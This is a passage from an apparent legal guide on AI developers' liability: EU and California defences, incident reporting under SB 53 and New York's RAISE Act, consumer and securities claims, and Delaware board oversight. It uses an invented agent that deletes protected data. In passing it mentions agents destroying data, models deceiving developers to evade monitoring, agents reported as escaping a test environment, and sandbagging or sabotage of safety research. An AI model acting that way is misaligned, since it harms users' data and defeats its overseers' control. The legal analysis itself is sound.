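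Courts can be strict about when a standard was published. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. A standards committee may well have discussed a danger for years before publishing, but the plaintiff needs evidence of those discussions.

### The European defence

Liability under the EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), doesn't depend on fault, so a developer can't defeat a claim by showing that it followed industry practice. The directive does allow a defence if the company proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect.

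The new rules cover software that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old 1985 directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have applied to a model released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

The word "objective" makes this a demanding test. The European Court of Justice explained the same phrase in *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the old directive. A company is judged by what the most advanced knowledge in the world could have revealed, provided that this knowledge was accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew or what its industry usually does. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, thought it would be unrealistic, for example, to expect a European manufacturer to know about the work of a researcher in Manchuria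 who published only in a local Chinese-language journal.

The defence depends on the state of knowledge when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer controlled it, and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control until it retires the model. The two alternatives leave a little room to argue for the earlier date, but the preamble mentions only the period of control. If researchers publish a way of finding the agent's fault six months after release, the developer probably can't rely on the fact that nobody knew of it at launch.

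Updates also limit another defence. A company can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a model began deleting files after an update in March, the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model worked well in January. It could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered what the March update would do.

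Member states can remove the knowledge defence. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and pass new ones for specific categories of product if these serve the public interest and are proportionate. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg didn't allow the defence for any product, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A developer could therefore be liable in one country but not in another on the same facts.

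The rules on evidence may affect developers even more, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the European Union directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily understood form, so a developer couldn't simply hand over a million lines of logs. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose what it should, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The company can rebut either presumption, but following every safety rule doesn't create a presumption that the product wasn't defective.

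The EU also uses "state of the art" in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In the code, the phrase describes a standard that developers have to meet. The code defines best practice as what the leading developers already accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. It asks signatories for evaluations that meet the more demanding standard, so a developer might do as much as all its competitors and still fall short. If a signatory was later sued and pleaded that its testing was "state of the art" because everyone tested the same way, the claimant could quote the definition in the code that the signatory had signed.

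### Trying the defence on an AI model

Developers often know that their models have a certain kind of fault but can't predict when it will appear. For example, nobody could have predicted which 3 of the 500 runs would end in a deletion. European courts have faced the same problem with other products. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court considered a reusable mineral water bottle that had exploded and injured a child because of a crack that inspection might not have found. It rejected the defence because manufacturers already knew that such bottles could have hidden cracks. An English judge reached a similar result in *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), where hospitals had given patients blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no test to show which. A Dutch court had accepted the defence two years earlier in a case about blood infected with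 HIV, so the question isn't completely settled.

Most of this reasoning counts against AI developers. The more often their system cards warn that agents can take destructive actions, the harder it will be for developers to claim that a destructive action was undiscoverable. Since January 2026, California has also barred one version of this argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though a developer sued there can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

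European and American law could reach different results when a fault is very rare. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data once in a million jobs. Testing it on three million jobs would have about a 95% chance of finding the fault and, at ten cents a job, would cost $300,000. If customers run a million jobs a month and each deletion causes a $500 loss, the fault costs them about $500 a month. An American jury applying the Hand formula would probably excuse the developer for not running the test. Under the EU's knowledge defence, the only question is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and an available test would probably have found it. If a court decided that such a rare failure made the agent defective, a European family that lost its photographs might win a claim that an American family would lose.

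If the fault appears only after ten hours of continuous work, though, three million short jobs might never reveal it. The developer could then argue that nobody had a method for finding it. The claimant would reply that the obvious method was to run the agent for ten hours, as the developer knew customers would.

Unpublished research is harder to classify. If a competing laboratory discovered in March that long tasks make agents forget instructions to keep data, and told nobody, the finding probably wouldn't be accessible knowledge under the European test, since an internal memo at another company is even harder to find than a local journal in Manchuria. It wouldn't be generally recognised knowledge in California either. If the laboratory shared the result privately with other developers, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, it would be accessible to members, but perhaps not to a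 small company outside the group.

The laboratory that made the discovery is in a much worse position. In the United States it has actual knowledge of the defect, whatever others know. In the EU it might argue that the test is objective and that its private results aren't part of the general state of knowledge, but a court is unlikely to believe that nobody could have discovered a defect that the company's own staff had found.

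Developers change their safety policies so quickly that all three meanings of "state of the art" are harder to prove. During the SaferAI assessment, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds. The earlier version referred to AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, while the new one refers only to a substantial acceleration. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. An expert who testifies in 2029 about what developers usually did in December 2026 could easily describe the practice of a year earlier or later, and an error of that size was enough to defeat the evidence in *Fillingane*.

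### What a lawyer checks, and what to keep

Before a developer relies on industry practice or the state-of-the-art defence, its lawyer should identify which meaning of "state of the art" applies to the claim. In a negligence case, what competitors did and what they could have known both matter. In a strict liability case in Pennsylvania, the court may exclude evidence that the company followed industry standards. For an EU claim, the lawyer should check whether the country allows the knowledge defence and whether the developer could still update the model when the harm happened.

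The lawyer should then look at the competitor with the strongest precautions as well as the typical one. If even one company asks users to confirm deletions, the plaintiff will probably find that company. It also helps to ask an engineer what the company could have built with the tools it had, because lawyers can mistake an unusual precaution for an impossible one.

For the agent in the invented case, the company should keep a dated file containing at least:

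- copies of competitors' frameworks, system cards and product instructions as they stood on the release date, since companies replace them online;
- the edition of each standard it followed, and any parts it chose not to follow;
- a search of published research on agents that delete data, with the search terms, the date and the name of the person who did it;
- the test protocol, the exact model version, and the testing methods the team considered and rejected;
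- the cost and measured effect of the confirmation step and of any alternatives;
- the date on which the company received any relevant result from another developer, an outside evaluator or a customer;
- a record of every update, with a fresh search of the research whenever an update could affect deletions.

The file could hurt the developer as well as help it. If the search finds a paper describing the same fault in another company's agent, the developer can no longer claim that the danger was unknown, and every month it leaves the fault in place will be harder to explain. But without a file, the developer might have to prove in 2029 that nobody could have known about the fault in 2026, and its only evidence might be the memories of engineers who have since left.

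## Statutory duties and the legal force of a company's own promises

The new statutes on frontier AI apply before anyone is hurt, and several require a company to keep promises it wrote itself. A lawyer assessing the agent that deleted protected data in 3 of 500 test runs therefore has to read both the statutes and everything the company has published about how it tests and releases models.

### California's SB 53

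SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The act is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

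A large developer must publish a safety framework for these risks and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. Normally every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its findings about the risks of using models inside the company.

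Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe to have already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, though this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

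The three deletions don't qualify. They might matter if the logs showed that the agent had hidden them from the company's monitoring, but the lawyer would still need evidence that hiding them made a catastrophe more likely.

California apparently considered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident to be below the reporting threshold too, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

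Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The act lets staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents sue over retaliation for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A tester who thinks the lawyers have played down a serious finding therefore has some protection if they take it to the attorney general.

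### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it much closer to SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The state's Department of Financial Services also gets broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the duties could become more detailed.

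Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires large developers to have independent audits (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes, regardless of the developer's revenue, that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

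The EU's code of practice spells out the AI Act's duties for developers that sign it. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, have to show in another way that they comply with the act.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Publication | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Broadly the same | Full documents go to the Commission, with public summaries where necessary |
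| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | General employment law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |

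For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it.

A single incident can require several reports with different deadlines. Suppose an agent escapes its operator's control and someone dies, and the developer discovers this on 1 March 2027. It must report to New York by 4 March, to the Commission by 11 March if it has signed the code, and to California by 16 March. The first report will probably contain mistakes, which the company should correct openly in the later ones because a plaintiff's lawyer may eventually compare all three.

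### Whether federal law will override the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override the state laws, or a court would have to find that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

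Congress has several proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require published frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors narrowed its effect on state laws after objections to an earlier draft, according to Capitol Releases. A Senate draft from September would go further by creating a federal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

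None of these proposals seems likely to become law before New York's start date, so a compliance officer should prepare for the RAISE Act. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but a developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also violate SB 53.

### One promise in OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work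 autonomously for long periods.

A few years ago, this dispute would mostly have affected OpenAI's reputation. Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the model had harmed anyone. The act excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow a framework on those grounds. If a judge agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the promise, OpenAI's honest belief in a narrower reading might excuse its statements about its compliance, but it would still have failed to follow its framework.

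The lawyer also has to check which document the statute covers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped the older policy's unilateral commitments to pause. California may therefore never have been able to enforce those commitments as part of a statutory framework. Even if they had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed them, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

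### Promises that mislead customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, even if the company didn't mean to mislead them.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. The FTC could use these to compare what each company told its customers with what its staff knew. The demands are a way to gather evidence, not an accusation that either company broke the law.

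The FTC would find it hard to build a deception case on OpenAI's promise about cybersecurity safeguards. A business buying a coding model might care whether the model could sabotage its work, but OpenAI could argue that few customers read safety frameworks or rely on them. The case would be stronger if a salesperson had repeated the promise.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order first, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 order, which arose from broken privacy promises.

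State consumer law can cost a company money sooner. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment.

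An incident too small to be reportable under SB 53 has thus led to a major lawsuit under much older laws. Penalties for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, and 400 of them would reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

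### What a company tells investors

SB 53 doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. Securities law often concerns exactly that loss.

When a company first sells shares to the public, it must describe the main risks in its registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in that document without proving that the company was dishonest or careless. Directors and the banks that underwrite the sale can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly. In most other securities fraud cases, investors must prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

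Anthropic filed for a public offering on 26 October 2026. According to Axios, it has said the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Such warnings protect a company only if they are accurate about what has already happened.

A company can be sued for telling investors that a problem might happen when it already has. In 2018, Google staff discovered that a fault in the social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors, which described such problems as hypothetical, had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue in *In re Alphabet* (2021), and the company later settled for $350 million. An AI developer would take a similar legal risk if it warned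 that its models "could" escape a test environment after one already had.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. Suppose a developer writes that it believes catastrophic risk from its models is low and that outside reviewers agree. If the reviewers agreed mainly because the models weren't yet very capable, as METR did about Anthropic's July models, investors would probably want to know.

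Securities law could apply to OpenAI's promise in the same way. If a developer told investors that it applied special safeguards to every model with high cybersecurity risk, but had made an undisclosed exception, the statement would be false. Investors would still have to show that the exception mattered to the value of their shares. That might be hard until the model caused a serious incident or a regulator intervened.

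### When breaking a statute proves negligence

Suppose a model without the promised safeguards disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The patient's family could use the promise in a negligence case even if no statute required the company to keep it.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court let a jury consider a police department's own driving rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. The rules were evidence of what reasonable care required but didn't define it. Indiana's Supreme Court gave a good reason for this limit in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a case about a customer who slipped on a wet floor. A company may set itself higher standards than the law requires, and courts shouldn't discourage that by treating every failure to meet them as negligence.

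Breaking a statute is more serious because an unexcused violation can prove breach by itself. This rule, called negligence per se, applies if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The violation must also have caused the harm. In California, such a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

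The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) shows how the purpose of a statute can defeat a claim. A shipowner failed to provide the animal pens that the law required, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading, so the plaintiff couldn't rely on the violation.

An online shop that lost its order book to the deleting agent would face the same problem with SB 53, because the act aims to prevent catastrophes. The hospital case is harder because the act covers events like autonomous cyberattacks, but California's legislature was concerned with incidents that injure more than 50 people, and this one killed a single patient. A judge could decide either way. The argument for applying the act would be much stronger if the attack had shut down a network of hospitals and injured 60 people.

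Many other violations can't support a claim because they didn't cause the injury. A developer that reported the hospital attack a week late would have broken the statute, but the late report couldn't have caused a death that had already happened. The victim of a second attack might have a claim based on the late report. Failing to apply safeguards promised in a framework can cause the first injury, so plaintiffs are most likely to rely on that violation.

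A judge might still hesitate to apply negligence per se to a standard that the defendant wrote, because two developers could behave identically and only the one with the stricter framework would have broken the statute. A court could avoid some of this unfairness by treating the violation as strong but not conclusive evidence of negligence.

In New York, violating a state statute can establish negligence by itself, but violating an agency's regulation is normally only some evidence of it. If the Department of Financial Services writes the detailed rules on frontier AI, those rules may therefore help plaintiffs less than the RAISE Act does.

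A developer can't block a negligence suit by complying with SB 53, because the act expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

### Writing the promise

The lawyer in the invented case could draft a release rule for the agent in several ways.

| Type of clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Firm promise | "We will not release an agent until it completes 3,000 consecutive test runs without deleting protected data." |
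| Conditional promise | "We will not release an agent that deleted protected data in testing unless our head of safety finds in writing that new safeguards make the risk acceptable." |
| Statement of intent | "We aim to release only agents that treat customers' data with care." |

If the company added the confirmation step and released the agent without more tests or a written finding, it would break both promises. The statement of intent would be much harder to challenge, because a plaintiff would have to show that the company never had this aim, for example by showing that it made no effort to protect data.

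The firm promise concerns a test, which the company can control. That is safer than promising a true failure rate below 0.1%, because no test can establish the exact rate. But the rule would often hold back an agent that was twice as reliable as the company wanted. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05% would have only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a deletion (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The clause should also limit retests, because the same agent would have about a 72% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if the engineers changed nothing.

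The conditional promise gives the company more freedom, but it also creates a written finding with someone's name on it. That finding could be good evidence of care if the head of safety approves the release after reading the three logs, but it will help the plaintiff if it omits the deletions.

In February 2026, Anthropic moved its pause commitment from the first kind of clause towards the second. Its earlier policy required it to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, with a limited exception for what competitors did. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders would struggle to prove that these conditions were met, because both depend largely on the company's own judgment.

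### Whether liability makes promises vague

Companies have an incentive to keep their promises vague if they can lose money for breaking specific ones, and court rulings can strengthen that incentive. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its compliance efforts in general terms and then admitted serious failures. A federal appeals court ruled against the investors because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. xAI's change from "would" to "may" in several of its safety commitments is consistent with this incentive, though it doesn't prove that fear of liability caused the change.

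The usual reply is that developers can no longer choose whether to publish commitments, because the new laws require it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

For California, this reply is only partly convincing. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments, so a developer can't leave one out. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the act sets no minimum level of safety or required degree of precision. A developer could write that it uses outside experts for assessments "where appropriate", and the attorney general would find it hard to prove a violation.

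The EU asks for more than California does. Signatories to its code of practice must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission can question a weak explanation before anything goes wrong, whereas California mostly has to wait until a developer breaks its own framework or misleads someone.

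California's maximum penalty of $1 million is probably too small to explain much of the vagueness in companies' promises by itself, since it is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Consumer, investor and injury suits can cost far more, and a precise promise can be evidence in all of them. Illinois's independent audits could encourage more precise promises, because an auditor can check whether an agent completed 3,000 clean runs much more easily than whether a company kept a promise to take care.

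## Taking a finding to the board

If the company in the invented case published the conditional promise, its head of safety must approve the agent's release in writing. The lawyer still has to decide whether the directors need to hear about the three deletions. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Caremark duty governs that question.

### Why carelessness isn't enough

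The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996). A health care company had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of serious problems reaches them. They can breach this duty by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring the red flags it reveals.

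Allen didn't expect many shareholders to win. Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, quotes him calling this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Zurn (2026), the judge in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explains that even gross negligence isn't enough, although in Delaware company law that already means something close to recklessness. A board has been careless if it skims the summary of the 500 runs, misunderstands the confidence interval and approves the release, but directors who know they never hear about failed tests, and prefer it that way, may have acted in bad faith.

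The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can sue without first asking the board only if they show that it can't judge the matter fairly, usually because too many directors would probably be liable themselves. They have to show this with specific facts before discovery starts, and most cases end at that stage.

If shareholders do prove bad faith, the directors lose their usual protection from damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and large companies routinely do so. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that the Caremark duty is part of the duty of loyalty, and Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, points out that these charter clauses don't cover disloyalty.

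### When the risk is central to the business

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died from eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company complied with some food safety rules, and its managers had received worrying reports. But no board committee dealt with food safety, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case continue even though nobody had shown that the directors received a warning and ignored it. The directors needed their own way to monitor a risk this central to the business and couldn't leave managers to decide what to tell them.

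Model safety is very probably that kind of risk for a frontier developer. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, finds no clear test for which risks count, but suggests that AI could qualify where it is the essence of a company's business. A larger company like Google could argue that AI is only one of its activities, but Boeing also had several divisions and that didn't help its directors.

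Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let them pursue both kinds of Caremark claim. The judge had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, but many of them came from Boeing's own documents.

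None of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. Employees could report concerns to an internal safety body, but it had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane, and the directors never heard about it.

The five months between the crashes are the most relevant period for a frontier developer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own assessment matched. Managers told the directors that the aircraft was safe. The directors didn't ask for more information, and in February 2019 they formally postponed any investigation until the regulators had finished. The second crash came the next month. A company would have much the same problem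 if its testers estimated a failure rate but its directors heard only that "testing went well".

Boeing's directors argued that they had monitored the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn replied that they had done so mainly to track production and revenue, and that a company can satisfy its regulator even if its board doesn't oversee safety. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't show that its board oversaw safety just by pointing to the reports it filed with California or the model it sent to a government tester.

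### The second Boeing case

The parties settled the first case for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and hadn't put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and shareholders sued again.

Zurn dismissed the new case on 13 August 2026. This time the directors had discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and one of its reports was meant to notify directors of serious incidents within 24 hours. The committee met within a day of the door plug blowing off.

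The shareholders' complaint against the directors listed 95 pages of those reports, covering inexperienced workers, defective parts, missing records and other problems, and treated nearly every one as a red flag. Zurn rejected this argument because it would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag has to make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith, and it has to concern something similar to what later went wrong. Many of the reports were about debris left in aircraft or lost tools, which had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

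The decision was generous to the directors on at least one point. Boeing workers sometimes wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step. Managers told the board that the problem had stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn saw no red flag because managers were still investigating causes and retraining staff. Another judge might have expected the directors to ask why two years of effort had achieved so little. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also describes the ruling as narrower than other recent ones.

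Zurn distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh as they think best, from breaches of the law, which they may not knowingly allow. She quoted the judge who ruled in favour of the directors of SolarWinds, a hacked software company, in 2022 and noted that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

This distinction could protect the directors of AI companies from many claims, because no law sets a maximum rate at which an agent may delete data. But the new statutes reduce that protection. Once SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, a director who learns that the company is violating that framework has learned of a breach of the law.

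### What the Meta trial left open

Almost no Caremark case reaches trial. Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks the July 2025 trial of claims against Meta's leaders may have been the first involving a director of a public company. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and others of letting Facebook violate users' privacy, which led to the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty. The case settled on the second day of trial, before Zuckerberg testified, so the court never ruled whether the directors had acted in bad faith. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025), no shareholder has ever won on the theory that a board completely failed to oversee its company.

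The settlement gives some idea of what such a claim is worth. Hals, writing for Reuters, reports that shareholders had sought $8 billion and that the company received $190 million, about 2.4% of that amount. Insurers paid the settlement, and the shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of it. The board also agreed to strengthen protections for whistleblowers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the court approved the deal in 2026.

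Directors of AI companies have even less guidance. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. About a month later, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* still found no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December.

### Officers have to pass it on

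Directors can act only on the information that reaches them, so they rely heavily on the executives below them to report problems. In *In re McDonald's* (2023), shareholders sued the company's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though an officer's duty is normally limited to their own area. Officers must gather information about that area and either deal with red flags or report them upwards. They may also have to report an especially serious red flag outside it. Officers, like directors, breach this duty only if they act in bad faith. Five weeks later, the judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem.

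At a frontier developer, the general counsel and chief compliance officer clearly owe this duty. Whether the head of safety counts as an officer depends on the company's structure. If the general counsel knows that the agent deletes protected data but tells the board only that "the agent met its release criteria", the omission could support a claim even if the statement is true.

Officers also have less protection than directors against claims of carelessness. Since 2022, Delaware has let charters protect certain senior officers, but not from claims that belong to the company. Shareholders will still often struggle to bring those claims. In the first Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers itself.

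### Deciding what goes up, and how fast

A board that received every odd test result would soon stop reading them. Boeing's lawyers made this point in the second case, arguing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A developer therefore needs written rules for which findings go to the board, and it should agree on them before anyone has a release date to protect. The rules might look like this:

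| Finding | Who decides what to do | When the board's safety committee hears |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that engineers understand and can fix before release | Safety lead | In a quarterly summary |
| An unexplained fault that could injure someone, or one that affects a published promise | Head of safety and general counsel, with the release on hold | Within five working days, and before release |
| A formal objection to a release by safety staff or an outside evaluator | The committee | Before release |
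| A death, an escape from the company's control, or an incident it may have to report to a regulator | Chief executive, after calling the committee's chair | Within 24 hours |

The deletions belong in the second row. The 24-hour limit in the last row matches the target Boeing adopted after its crashes and leaves the committee two days to ask questions before New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

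Safety staff should also be able to write directly to the committee's chair. Otherwise a manager who wants to release the agent can block an objection by classifying the fault as one that engineers understand. At Boeing, it was only after the second crash that a director proposed sending safety concerns to a board committee.

Some warnings concern the reporting system itself. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* gives the example of automated monitoring that produces suspiciously steady alert rates or conflicts with outside evidence. If the reviewing model detects no wrongful deletions in a month when 40 customers complain about missing files, the committee should hear about the mismatch.

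Directors don't need to understand how a language model works. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on competent experts, though Matera warns that this doesn't cover blind reliance. Directors should at least know who ran the test, what it left out and whether any qualified expert disagrees.

The minutes should record which paper the directors read, the main questions and answers, the options they rejected, any dissent, and who must do what by when. They don't need to be a transcript. In the first Boeing case, the shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents before they sued, and the judge thought it reasonable to infer that evidence helpful to the directors didn't exist if it was missing from those documents. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited such requests to formal records, including minutes and board papers, so the content of those records now matters even more. Legal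 advice should go in a separate document, where it has a better chance of staying privileged.

Someone also has to check that the decision led to action. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign clear responsibility for critical risks and record how they handled those risks. In practice, the company secretary can keep a list of open actions, and the committee can start each meeting with the overdue ones.

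### A one-page paper on the deletions

Suppose the engineers have changed the model, and in one of the three logs the agent repeated the instruction before it deleted the data. The committee paper could read as follows.

| | |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to release the agent on 1 February 2027, and on what conditions. |
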